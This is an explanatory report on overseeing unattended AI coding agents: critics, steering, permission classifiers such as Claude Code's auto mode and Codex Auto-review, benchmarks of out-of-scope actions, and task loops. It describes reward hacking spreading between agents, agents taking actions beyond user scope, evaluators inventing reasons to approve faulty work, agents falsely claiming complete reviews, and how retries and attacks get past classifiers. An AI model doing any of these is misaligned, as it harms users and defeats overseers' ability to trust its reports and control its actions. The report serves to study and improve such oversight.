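Specific advice works better than stock phrases. LivePlan has a fixed message for each pattern, such as telling the agent that it keeps repeating an action and should consider whether that helps. With only these messages, an agent based on DeepSeek-V3 solved 25.0% of one set of tasks, compared with 21.8% with no advice. When a stronger model wrote advice for each situation, the agent solved 34.1%.

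A critic that gives very specific advice can end up writing much of the code itself. Gandhi and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 as the critic for a weaker agent, which solved 8.8% of tasks alone, 26.8% with general advice and 40.6% with detailed advice. But with detailed advice, the agent was largely copying. In 23 of the 50 tasks the researchers examined, more than 30% of the lines in the final change came straight from the critic, compared with one task in 50 under general advice. They call this "backseat driving". When it happens, the critic's work also needs to be reviewed.

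Wrong advice can be worse than no advice. In another of Liu and colleagues' examples, a planner told an agent to change a file that didn't exist. The agent spent its first ten steps looking for the file and never fixed the bug, which it had fixed in an earlier run without the plan. Patel and colleagues measured the same risk by giving plans to agents in 178 runs that had originally succeeded. With plans from a weaker planner, 26 of the tasks failed, compared with ten with plans from GPT-5.6 Sol and ten when the agents resumed without a plan.

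An agent may also ignore the advice. Nanda and colleagues examined a sample of runs in which Wink had not helped, and found that the agent had ignored the instructions in 37% of them.

### Changing the model's computation

In *Human Interventions as Labels*, Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026) correct a model without telling it anything, by adjusting its activations (the numbers it computes internally while it processes text). Researchers call this "steering", but it is unrelated to the control function of the same name.

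The error here is asking an unnecessary question, as when the user writes "ship the draft addressed to Sam" and the agent asks which draft they mean, even though only one fits. A rule with access to the right answer took the place of the human supervisor. Two people who judged samples of the episodes largely agreed with the rule's output.

The researchers used the rule's verdicts to learn how to read from the activations whether the model is about to ask a question and whether it represents the request as ambiguous. If it is about to ask but does not represent the request as ambiguous, a program shifts the activations in the direction associated with acting. In three sets of 200 episodes with a small Qwen model, this reduced failures from 91 to 24, from 86 to 17, and from 95 to 16. A written instruction not to ask unnecessary questions made the results worse in all three sets.

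As a control, the researchers shifted the activations in a "style" direction, which they obtained by telling the model always to ask or never to ask. This had no effect on the Qwen model. On a second model, gemma-2-2b, it worked better than the intended direction, cutting the simulated supervisor's workload by 89% compared with 63%. The researchers conclude that the selectivity comes from the condition that determines when to intervene, while the best direction depends on the model.

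The tasks were tiny, and only five of thirteen model families were suitable for the study. The method also requires access to a model's internals, which customers of commercial models don't have. A side finding is easier to apply. Some agents kept repeating a question the user had already answered. The researchers first thought this was a fault in the model, but the repetition stopped once the harness showed the agent its own earlier question.

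### Checking the fix

Most of these systems don't check whether a fault they reported has been fixed. AppLooper, built by He and colleagues, checks this with separate agents. Simulated users try out each new version of an application. A testing agent, which isn't allowed to change the code, tries to reproduce earlier failures, and another agent compares the revision with what the application's owner asked for. The system records which version each finding and retest applies to, so the owner can't mistake an old version's pass for the new version's.

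In a study with 30 participants, 20 preferred the application AppLooper produced, and three preferred one from a simpler system that also had an independent evaluator. These preferences do not show how many faults remained.

A retest should also cover cases beyond the original complaint. After the yen error, the supervisor could test a purchase in Korean won, which also has no smaller unit in use, to see whether the agent had corrected the general rule or only its handling of yen.

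### Fixes that satisfy only the check

Suppose the only check is to buy the 500-yen mug. The agent could add a line of code that returns the right price for that mug alone. The test would pass, but customers would still pay a hundred times too much for every other item priced in yen. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, which means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded.

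Such a cheat may remain a problem even after a supervisor catches it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments run in November with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade writing code for particular test inputs and told agents to report any task they could not complete as specified. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work.

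Rejecting a cheat only partly deterred later agents from copying it. In one experiment, a reviewing model read each submission and approved one of 172 cheats. The next agent saw the cheat in the record, nearly always labelled "rejected", and 59 of 172 agents (34%) still cheated. In another experiment, the share of agents that copied a cheat fell from 96% to 68% when a note was added that an audit had reversed its acceptance and penalised it. Vaid suggests that even a rejected cheat shows the next agent a method that works.

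The instructions also had a strong effect, so it is hard to determine how much of the 34% is due to the example. When lone agents with no example to copy were told that code passing the visible tests counts as accepted, 30 of 68 cheated. In a comparison group with an empty record and no such sentence in the instructions, only 4 of 68 did.

Warnings worked best before anyone had accepted the cheat. After an honest agent pointed out the faulty test in the team's chat, 20% of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, but 82% copied one that the record marked as accepted. Most experiments used a single OpenAI model, and the pattern doesn't hold for every model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. The rates also come from tasks that no honest solution could pass, so they are not rates for ordinary work.

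For an overnight run, it may help to keep the next agent from seeing a cheat. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem in 70% of cases within the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the rate was 39%. Vaid leaves to future research whether deleting a rejected cheat from the shared record would stop it from spreading.

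## Gating: deciding which actions may take effect

A person may refuse an action even if it would work exactly as the agent intended. The agent's script might have converted the web shop's live database without error. The developer still refused, because a failure would have damaged real orders and, separately, because nobody had agreed to any change there. A program that gates actions therefore has to judge both how much harm an action could do and whether the person has permitted it.

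### Danger and permission

Actions in the payment-library job can fall into any of four combinations.

| | Permitted | Not permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Little harm possible | Running the shop's tests | Rewording the newsletter template, which version control can restore |
| Serious harm possible | Putting the new version live after the owner has agreed | Converting the orders in the live database |

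A program that judges whether an action is dangerous needs facts about the system, such as what a command changes and whether a backup exists, and it can often look these up. To judge whether the action is permitted, it needs to know what somebody has agreed to, which it can't determine from the command or the agent's technical access. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (*Let the Agent Do It?*, 2026) interviewed a developer who gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project. The agent also changed other projects, which its access allowed but the request did not.

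When a person approves an action, the approval creates the permission. The developer's "Put it live" authorized the release, even though the opening request hadn't mentioned one. A permission checker can only look for permission that a person has already given or implied.

Products also differ in which combinations they try to stop. OpenAI (2026) describes running Codex with a reviewing program that can approve low-risk actions, and high-risk ones if the user has sufficiently authorized them. Under that rule, the agent could reword the newsletter template. The rule makes sense for preventing damage, but it doesn't keep the agent within what the person asked for.

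### How well people judge permission prompts

In its original setup, Claude Code asked the user before running most commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users accept 93% of these prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the share at 97%. The company attributes this to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention when they are repeatedly asked the same kind of question.

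A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are fatigued. If only one request in a hundred is objectionable, a perfectly attentive reviewer will approve 99%. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, so they don't agree to everything, but a plan contains more to disagree with than a single command. Measuring attention requires seeing how people respond to requests they should refuse.

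Anthropic commissioned such an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in a prepared environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, the company's automatic replacement for these prompts, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that testers had approved. Of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, testers refused six and approved 110.

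The testers had no code or customers of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. Anthropic was also testing its own product. The results don't include how many harmless commands either side refused. Because the commands were plainly dangerous, the experiment also provides little evidence about judging whether a command is permitted.

People did much better in a study of everyday tasks. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails, travel and purchases. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and seven went beyond them. Participants who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that overreached. These conditions were favourable, since each prompt described the consequences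 in plain language, more than a third of the actions were out of bounds, and the whole job took little more than two minutes.

Their decisions depended heavily on the action. Of 34 participants, 30 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only seven let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. Twelve let it permanently delete an old timesheet, and twelve let it read private messages. Many who allowed the phone call may have liked the idea. Yan counts the call as overreach because the task didn't include it, but in ordinary use the participant's click would have authorized it.

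In a second group, a model reviewed the actions first and flagged the doubtful ones for the participant to decide. It flagged all seven cases of overreach, but participants blocked only 53.9% of them. So even a checker that recognises every overreach offers limited protection if it relies on a person's hurried answer.

A third group wrote standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and then approved two thirds of the overreach that the assistant asked about. After statistical adjustment, the share of overreach this group blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than among the people who decided on everything. Yan didn't establish why. "Ask" is also a problem for an unattended run, because it postpones the decision to a time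 when nobody is there.

Developers' own accounts also suggest that their attention is patchy. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approve at least one type of action without close review. The share was nearly as high, at 61%, among those who carefully review most or all of the agent's code. Developers who had heard of security incidents or worrying practices were more likely to approve actions without close review (70% against 43%), even after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long they had used agents. Developers who inspect a line-by-line comparison of old and new code were more careful with several risky types of action. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% of practitioners believed they read permission requests carefully, and a third said they had become less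 careful over time.

A user can't always tell what an action will do by reading the approval prompt carefully. A prompt that shows `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't make the command's effect clear, with some reports involving both.

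### Claude Code's auto mode

Auto mode sorts actions into three tiers. In the first, the harness immediately allows tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading and searching files, along with commands that the user has specifically allowed. It suspends very broad permissions, such as one covering all Python commands, because these would let almost anything through. In the second tier, it allows edits inside the project folder, which the user can inspect and undo through version control. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to the third tier, where a language model that Anthropic calls the transcript classifier reviews them.

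The classifier works in two stages. It first gives a one-word verdict, with instructions to block if in doubt. If the verdict is to allow, the harness executes the action. Otherwise, the classifier considers the same information again and reasons step by step before deciding. The second stage removes most false alarms but also lets through some dangerous actions that the first had caught.

| Test set | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
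|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | Harmless calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 invented attempts to leak data | Actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's prose or the tools' outputs. Otherwise, an agent's persuasive argument that an action is safe, or instructions an attacker planted in a web page (prompt injection), could influence its decision. The classifier also performed worse on the set of 52 actions when the prose and outputs were included. But without them, it may lack facts it needs. For example, if an agent looks up a list of jobs and cancels number 4127, the classifier receives the number but not the list that shows whose job it is.

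The classifier is instructed to treat whatever the agent decides on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise, so "clean up my branches" doesn't permit deleting a batch of them. A direct request counts as permission. *Ajar* (2026), a study of defences for agents, reports that auto mode allowed every tested call when the user's own message contained the instruction to make it.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated the user's words as consent. For example, it treated the request "Clean up the PR" as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its side effects.

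When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. This limits how often an agent can retry, but at a miss rate of 17%, an agent that makes three independent attempts would still get at least one past the classifier 43% of the time.

In March, Claude Code ended the process at these limits if it had no interface for asking a person. According to Anthropic's current documentation, *Permission modes*, the blocked action doesn't run but the agent now keeps working. It can finish other parts of the job, but repeated blocks no longer end an unattended run.

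Auto mode is now the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor. Runs without an interface start in manual mode, and the harness denies any call that would need approval unless the developer has arranged for it beforehand, for instance by allowing that command or turning on auto mode. Claude Code also denies an action if the classifier fails to return a decision.

Anthropic examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems, devised attacks to get past the classifier. The classifier missed 12% of them at first, and 7% after Anthropic gave it more information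 about the surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public.

### Codex's Auto-review

Codex's main protection is a sandbox that the operating system enforces around the agent. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the agent by default has no network access and can typically reach only the current workspace. It works freely inside the sandbox but must request approval to go outside it. With Auto-review on, these requests go to a separate agent instead of the user.

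This reviewer receives more information than Claude Code's classifier. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, it receives tool outputs and the agent's visible updates as well as the user's messages and the tool calls, and it can run its own read-only checks. It doesn't receive the agent's hidden reasoning. It is better able to find out whose job number 4127 is, but it also reads text that an attacker may have planted.

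*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied seven. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. A person would therefore have answered three questions instead of 720. These numbers don't measure the reviewer's accuracy, which would require knowing how many of the 713 approved actions should have been stopped.

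The researchers measured misses using invented cases. The reviewer denied 90.3% of actions in which an overeager agent would have leaked data, weakened security or done something irreversible. It denied 99.3% of prompt-injection attacks in three categories, such as stealing passwords, and 90.2% when the test also included attacks that delete or tamper with data. The researchers say most of the additional misses weren't serious.

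After three denials in a row, or ten in the last fifty reviews, OpenAI's Codex interrupts the turn. The user can then approve one exact action for a single retry, but the reviewer checks it again and may still refuse it. Auto-review is optional, and by default approval requests go to the user.

A third maker, the code editor company Cursor, lets its classifier open files before deciding, so it can read a script instead of guessing from its name. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak, reports that the classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and that about 7% of chats involve at least one interruption. It gives no miss rate. Cursor has made the classifier the default for new users. During development, the team ran the same test cases repeatedly. When the results were inconsistent, such as six allowed and four blocked, they usually found that the classifier's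 instructions were too vague.

None of these gates is meant to review every action. At the web shop, an agent that removed the old transaction numbers from the code would only be editing files in its own project. Claude Code would allow this in its second tier, and Codex would allow it inside the sandbox, so no checker would examine the change, even though it breaks the bookkeeping.

### From error rates to a night's work

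A gate's usefulness also depends on how common dangerous actions are. Suppose several agents together propose *N* actions in a night, and a share *p* of them are dangerous. With a miss rate *m* and a false-block rate *f*, the gate lets *Npm* dangerous actions through and blocks *N*(1 − *p*)*f* harmless ones.

In Anthropic's measurements, auto mode let through 17% of dangerous actions and blocked 0.4% of harmless ones. At those rates, if ten of 10,000 actions were dangerous, the gate would let about two of them through (10 × 0.17 = 1.7) and block about eight. It would also block about 40 harmless actions (9,990 × 0.004), so only about one block in six would be justified. That share changes greatly with the number of dangerous actions.

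| Dangerous actions in 10,000 | Get through | Correctly blocked | Harmless actions blocked | Share of blocks that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 40 | 2% |
| 10 | 1.7 | 8.3 | 40 | 17% |
| 100 | 17 | 83 | 40 | 68% |

A false block usually means the agent has to try again, whereas a miss could mean 10,000 customers are charged twice, so it can make sense to accept many false blocks to avoid one miss, up to a point. The first stage of auto mode alone would let through fewer than one of the ten dangerous actions but would block about 850 harmless ones, and an agent might get little done that night. If a person had to review those blocks in the morning, approval fatigue would return.

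The 17% is uncertain because it comes from only 52 actions, of which the classifier missed about nine. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%, or one to three misses out of ten. Careless human review would do much worse, letting through between eight and nine out of ten at the rate in Anthropic's experiment.

### When the request doesn't state its limits

*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, November 2026) gives a far less favourable picture of these products. The study tested Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on AmPermBench, a set of 128 tasks in which an agent has to cancel jobs, restart services, or clean up stored files or code branches. An answer key for each task defines the authorization scope, which here means the objects the agent may change. An earlier test with the same benchmark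 found that auto mode approved most out-of-scope actions.

In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of ticket numbers. According to the answer key, the agent could delete only the user's own files, but the request didn't mention ownership. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files, and the checker approved.

| Checker | Out-of-scope actions approved | Permitted actions blocked |
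|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

Codex and Qwen Code blocked permitted actions slightly more often than out-of-scope ones. Claude Code did the reverse, but the difference was not statistically significant for any of the three. This sample therefore provides no good evidence that the checkers could tell permitted actions from out-of-scope ones. The verdicts also varied between attempts. When the researchers resubmitted Claude Code's 24 out-of-scope actions, the checker missed 10 in one round and 16 in another.

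Agents proposed out-of-scope actions more often when the request was vaguer. They almost never did so when the user named the exact target, but when the user gave only a range of tickets and didn't write "my", Codex did so in 75% of requests and the other two agents in 31%.

Yang and colleagues then looked for the cause by replaying the recorded actions under different conditions, without executing them. Replacing the checker with a stronger model from the same company didn't help Codex or Qwen Code. Claude Code's misses dropped from 10 to 1, but only because the stronger model refused to answer at the second stage and the harness treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 permitted actions, Claude Code's false blocks rose from 23 to 134.

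More information about the targets didn't solve the problem either. The researchers built a common checking procedure and ran it with nine models, which on average missed 58% of out-of-scope actions with the usual information, 62% when they also saw tool outputs, and 59% when they saw details such as each object's owner as well. Telling a model that a file belongs to a colleague doesn't help if nothing limits the task to the user's own files.

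Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke only rules that appeared in neither the request nor any earlier tool output. So the researchers added a sentence to each request stating the scope, for instance that the agent may delete only files in the development environment that belong to Alex and to the login component. They took the scope from the answer key.

| Checker | Misses, original request | Misses, scope stated | False blocks, original request | False blocks, scope stated |
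|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell. Making the settings stricter or looser can't achieve this, because it only trades one kind of error for the other. Codex's range covers two rounds, and its drop in false blocks could be due to chance.

Information about the targets became useful once the scope was explicit. In the common procedure, stating the scope reduced misses from 58% to 9%, and adding tool outputs reduced them further to 2%. The outputs helped most with cancelling jobs, where the command contains only a number. With the scope stated, the models missed 60% of forbidden cancellations without the outputs and 4% with them. Auto mode's classifier doesn't normally see tool outputs, which protects it against planted instructions but also withholds information that reduced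 misses here.

Codex's reviewer also made a different kind of mistake. It approved some actions even though it had identified them as not permitted by the user, much as it would with the newsletter template. The reviewer rates how well the user has authorized an action and how risky the action is. In the second round with the scope stated, it gave 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions a low rating for authorization. It blocked all 46 of these that it rated high-risk, but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk, usually noting that the effect was small or reversible.

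Finally, the three agents repeated all 128 tasks with the scope stated from the beginning. In these 384 runs, none proposed an action the researchers labelled out of scope. The share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code, from 34% to 99% for Codex and from 21% to 49% for Qwen Code, which often got stuck for other reasons. Because the agents stayed within limits they knew about, the checkers had nothing to catch, so the reruns can't show how well the checkers would have worked.

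### Why the makers' figures look so much better

Auto mode missed 17% of actions in Anthropic's test and 54% in AmPermBench, probably mainly because the tests define a mistake differently. In each of Anthropic's 52 cases, an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards. OpenAI's invented cases involve leaks, weakened security and irreversible damage. Both sets mostly test whether a checker recognises danger and insists on clear consent. Many of AmPermBench's out-of-scope actions, however, look like ordinary cleanup and count as mistakes only under its answer key.

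A checker can't apply a limit that isn't in its records, as with the two web shops that differed only in their bookkeeping. The 54% to 93% range therefore reflects missing information at least as much as the checkers' judgment. But missing information doesn't fully explain the result. Auto mode's instructions treat anything the agent chooses itself as unauthorized, and its maker's examples of actions to block include cancelling a job because its name resembles that of the job the user meant. A consistently strict checker would have blocked or queried many of these actions, but also many permitted ones.

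The false-block rates differ for another reason. Anthropic calculated its 0.4% from everyday tool calls, most of them harmless, while AmPermBench consists almost entirely of deletions, cancellations and restarts, which warrant suspicion. A developer whose agent mostly edits code should expect a rate closer to Anthropic's. The higher rates are more relevant to one whose agent cleans up shared servers at night. Because the benchmark deliberately leaves scope unclear, neither set of rates shows how often errors occur in ordinary work.

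The improvement after stating the scope is also limited as evidence. The added sentences came from the answer key, so they were complete and correct by design and contained exactly the rules the researchers used to judge the actions. The experiment shows that checkers can mostly apply such rules, but not that people can write them. Yang and colleagues didn't test partial or mistaken statements, or attackers who adapt to the checker.

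### Writing the scope down

For the payment-library job, the developer could write, "You may change files in the shop's folder and anything on the test copy. Don't touch the live shop, the live database or anything the bookkeeper uses." Even if the developer remembers the bookkeeper, the last limit helps only if the agent or the checker can find out which records the bookkeeper's software reads.

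How reliably a limit holds also depends on where the developer writes it. Auto mode's classifier treats a sentence such as "don't push" as a reason to block matching actions until the user withdraws it. But the classifier rereads the conversation each time, so Anthropic warns that the limit can be lost when the harness shortens a long conversation to save space. A deny rule in the settings avoids this problem, although the study of CLAUDE.md files found that few written rules have an exact equivalent there. Permissions must be more specific than prohibitions, so "you can force-push" has no effect unless the user also names the branch.

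Some limits apply to every task, so an organization can record them once. By default, the classifier treats only the working folder and the online repositories connected to it as trusted. Anthropic lets organizations add other repositories, storage areas and web domains to the trusted list, which also prevents false blocks.

A program could also try to work out the scope from the task. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, trained a small language model to read a task description and predict which of 15 permissions the job requires, such as reading a database or sending email outside the company. The agent then receives only the credentials for those permissions. This gate acts before the run, so the agent can't misuse credentials it never received.

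On 100 test tasks from an invented company, the model granted at least one unnecessary permission in 23% of cases and withheld a necessary one in 21%. Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger general-purpose model, granted too much in 42% and too little in 11%. None of the settings met the standard Noyan had set in advance for practical use. In an unattended run, a task that lacks a necessary permission would probably fail or wait until morning.

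Even a perfect prediction of what a task requires can include something the person hasn't agreed to. Replacing the payment library eventually requires converting the orders in the live database, so a program that predicts requirements might well grant access to that database, even though the developer wanted the conversion to wait. If the program showed its list of permissions at six o'clock, the developer could remove the live database from it before going home.

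## Decomposing: dividing the work and saying when each part is done

The web shop's developer divided the payment-library job into checkout and refunds in a single message: "Do checkout first. Start on refunds only when checkout passes its tests." The developer also set the order of the work and made passing the tests the criterion for finishing checkout.

It leaves out everything after refunds. The developer meant to try the finished shop, call the owner and only then release the new version, but had not written those steps down. In chat this is fine, because the person can send the next step when the last one is done. Before an unattended run, somebody has to write down the remaining steps, which is one reason developers put so much effort into planning.

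### What a check between steps is worth

Suppose a job has twenty steps, each with a 98% chance of success, and any failed step spoils the result. If the steps fail independently, the job succeeds with probability 0.98²⁰, or about 67%.

Now add a check after every step. It catches 80% of failures, never rejects good work and allows one retry, which is as likely to succeed as the first attempt. The probability that a step ends well is then

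0.98 + 0.02 × 0.8 × 0.98 ≈ 0.9957

and all twenty steps end well about 92% of the time. A single check at the very end, with the same catch rate and one complete restart, would give only about 85%, and the restart would repeat all the work.

The check missed more than nine in ten of the remaining failures. Unlimited retries would therefore add only half a percentage point, whereas a check that caught 95% of failures would bring the total to 97% with a single retry. A developer with a spare hour before going home would gain more from improving the check than from adding retries.

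*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses the same model to ask how long a task an agent can manage without checks. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, the number of steps it can complete with overall probability *s* is

*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*

An agent has an even chance of completing 34 steps if it is 98% accurate per step, and 69 steps if it is 99% accurate.

### Failures that are not independent

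Real runs don't fit this model well. In *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), Wan, Nourian and colleagues tested 19 AI models on small jobs, such as renewing an expired login or fetching a reading, in simulated web services. The models passed 93% of these jobs when given one at a time. If failures were independent, they would have passed 41% of chains of twenty jobs, but they passed 74%, excluding two groups of chains that almost every model struggled with. Part of the difference is because the grading skips some intermediate steps in a chain. The rest is probably because a model that copes with the early jobs tends to cope with the later ones too.

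In 169 of 219 failed runs, the agent did everything correctly on the simulated services but then gave a wrong or incomplete final answer. Nearly all of these runs came from two of the simulated environments. For those jobs, one good check of the final answer would have been more useful than many checks along the way.

Dependence can also make a run worse. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) cites experiments in which a model's earlier errors led to further errors, though not when the model reasoned before answering. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, concludes that runs tend to either go fine or go badly wrong, and that nobody can yet reliably predict which.

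Checks can also fail together. The web shop's tests omit yen, so they would miss the same error in checkout, in refunds and after every retry. Some steps, such as running a test, are safe to retry, but others aren't. If an agent repeats a refund because the confirmation didn't arrive, the customer may get the money twice.

### Plans and task lists in long-running harnesses

AI companies have published several designs that divide work without a person. In one that Anthropic described in November 2025, an "initializer" agent turns a request, such as building a copy of the chat program Slack, into files that include a list of features (AI Engineer, 2026). Each session starts with no memory of the one before, so later sessions use these files to work through the list one feature at a time. According to ericfode's summary of *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, agents had previously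 tried to build everything at once and filled the context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in. Later sessions had also seen the existing progress and declared the whole project finished.

In a newer design, Anthropic divides the roles among three agents. A planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a specification. A generator builds the application in "sprints", one feature at a time, and an evaluator clicks through the running program as a user would. Before each sprint, the generator and evaluator agree in writing on what will count as done. The agreement for one sprint, which covered the level editor of a program for making video games, had 27 criteria. The run cost more than twenty times as much as one by a single agent, but only the three-agent run produced a playable game. The evaluator first needed several rounds of adjustment, because it tended to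 find real faults and then produce reasons to approve the work anyway.

Cursor started with agents of equal status that claimed tasks in a shared file. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that twenty agents got about as much done as two or three, because they spent most of their time waiting for access to the file. When Cursor removed the waiting, the agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. Cursor then had planners create tasks and workers complete them, with a judge deciding after each cycle whether to continue. This solved most of the coordination problems, although some agents still run far too long.

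| Project | Reported effort | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, music program | About 4 hours, $124 | Usable for a short song. In the second round of testing, the record button still captured no sound |
| Cursor, web browser | Close to a week | More than a million lines of code |
| Cursor, move to a different programming framework | More than three weeks | Passed automated checks but still needed careful review |
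| Anthropic, C compiler (16 agents) | Nearly 2,000 sessions, $20,000 | 100,000 lines of code, able to build the Linux operating system kernel |

The compiler figures come from Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*. Fortune (2026) described the Cursor project as buggy and incomplete. These are mostly companies' accounts of their own showpieces, so they show that such runs are possible but not how often they fail.

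The right size for a unit also changes with the model. When Anthropic moved its three-agent design from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, it dropped the sprints, and the generator worked coherently for over two hours without them. An older model, Sonnet 4.5, had rushed to finish as it neared the end of its context window, so the harness regularly restarted it. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* cites the need for these restarts as a design assumption that newer models made obsolete.

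### Loops with a stopping condition

A harness can also leave the plan to the agent and keep restarting it until the work meets a stated condition. In the simplest version, the "Ralph loop", a short script repeatedly gives the agent the same instructions. Each round starts with an empty conversation, and only the files carry over. Macedo (2026), in *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*, says such a loop needs a trigger, a goal, a way to verify the result, a stopping rule and a memory outside the conversation.

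Claude Code has a built-in version called `/goal`. The web shop's developer might write:

```
/goal All tests in tests/checkout pass, and a test purchase in
each accepted currency charges the price shown. Print the results
of both. Don't change existing tests. Stop after 20 turns.
```

After each turn, the harness sends this condition and the conversation to a small, fast model, which classifies the condition as met, not yet met or impossible. If it is not met yet, the agent starts another turn with the model's reason as guidance. According to Anthropic's documentation, the evaluating model can't run commands or open files. It can read a test result the agent has printed, but it can't check an unsupported claim that the tests passed. For a firmer check, the developer can add a hook that runs the tests whenever the agent tries to stop.

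OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* calls the equivalent feature a "completion contract". OpenAI also tells users to think of it as a background task they don't need to monitor, because Codex stops once it is confident that it has reached the stopping condition. A developer can rely on that more if the confidence comes from a test.

A loop can also stop without succeeding. Macedo recommends separate names for success, nothing to do, blocked, stalled and out of budget, so that nobody mistakes a run that ran out of budget for a finished one. In the `/goal` example, the limit of 20 turns is part of the condition, so the evaluating model might accept a run that only used up its turns. Requiring a closing report on which tests still fail would be safer.

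Macedo also classified 50 published loops by their main form of verification. Twenty-five relied on a deterministic check, such as a test with a fixed expected result, eleven on a model's judgment, ten on a fixed rule, three on evidence that arrives later, and one on a person. Macedo read the descriptions but didn't run the loops, so the count reflects what their designers intended.

### End conditions a program can test

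The developer's original request was that checkout and refunds "must work as they do now". A person understands this immediately, but a program can test it only after someone specifies what to compare.

| End condition | Can a program test it? |
|---|---|
| All checkout tests pass, and no existing test has changed | Yes, immediately |
| A purchase in each accepted currency charges the price shown | Yes, in the test shop |
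| The bookkeeper's software finds the day's payments | Not until two in the morning after the release, unless somebody connects it to the test shop |
| Checkout and refunds work as they do now | Only for the behaviour that the program compares |
| Customers will like the new card form | No, though a model can offer an opinion |

One way to approach "as they do now" is to make the same purchases in the old and new versions and list every difference in the stored records. The list would have included the changed transaction numbers, even though nobody had thought of the bookkeeper. It would also have included many harmless differences, so somebody would still have to decide which ones matter.

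People can write testable conditions without knowing any code. In an example from He and colleagues, the owner of a to-do application asks for a "Today" filter and a choice of reminder intervals. The request counts as satisfied only if a task due today is still under "Today" after the page reloads, and if its card shows the chosen interval. AppLooper fixes the initial requirement before development starts and limits the work to 20 rounds.

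### Claims that unfinished work is complete

Without a test, the harness depends on the agent's own report. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, examined how far such reports can be trusted. They asked agents based on twelve models to review collections of files, such as a billing service's code, and recorded which files each agent read. A file counted as read if even one of its distinctive lines reached the model.

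In 774 of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread. It falsely claimed a complete review in 409 of these runs, didn't mention the gap in 213 and admitted it in 152. Agents that made false claims missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32% for agents that had read something from every file. The researchers designed the tasks to be laborious because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, so these rates don't apply to ordinary work.

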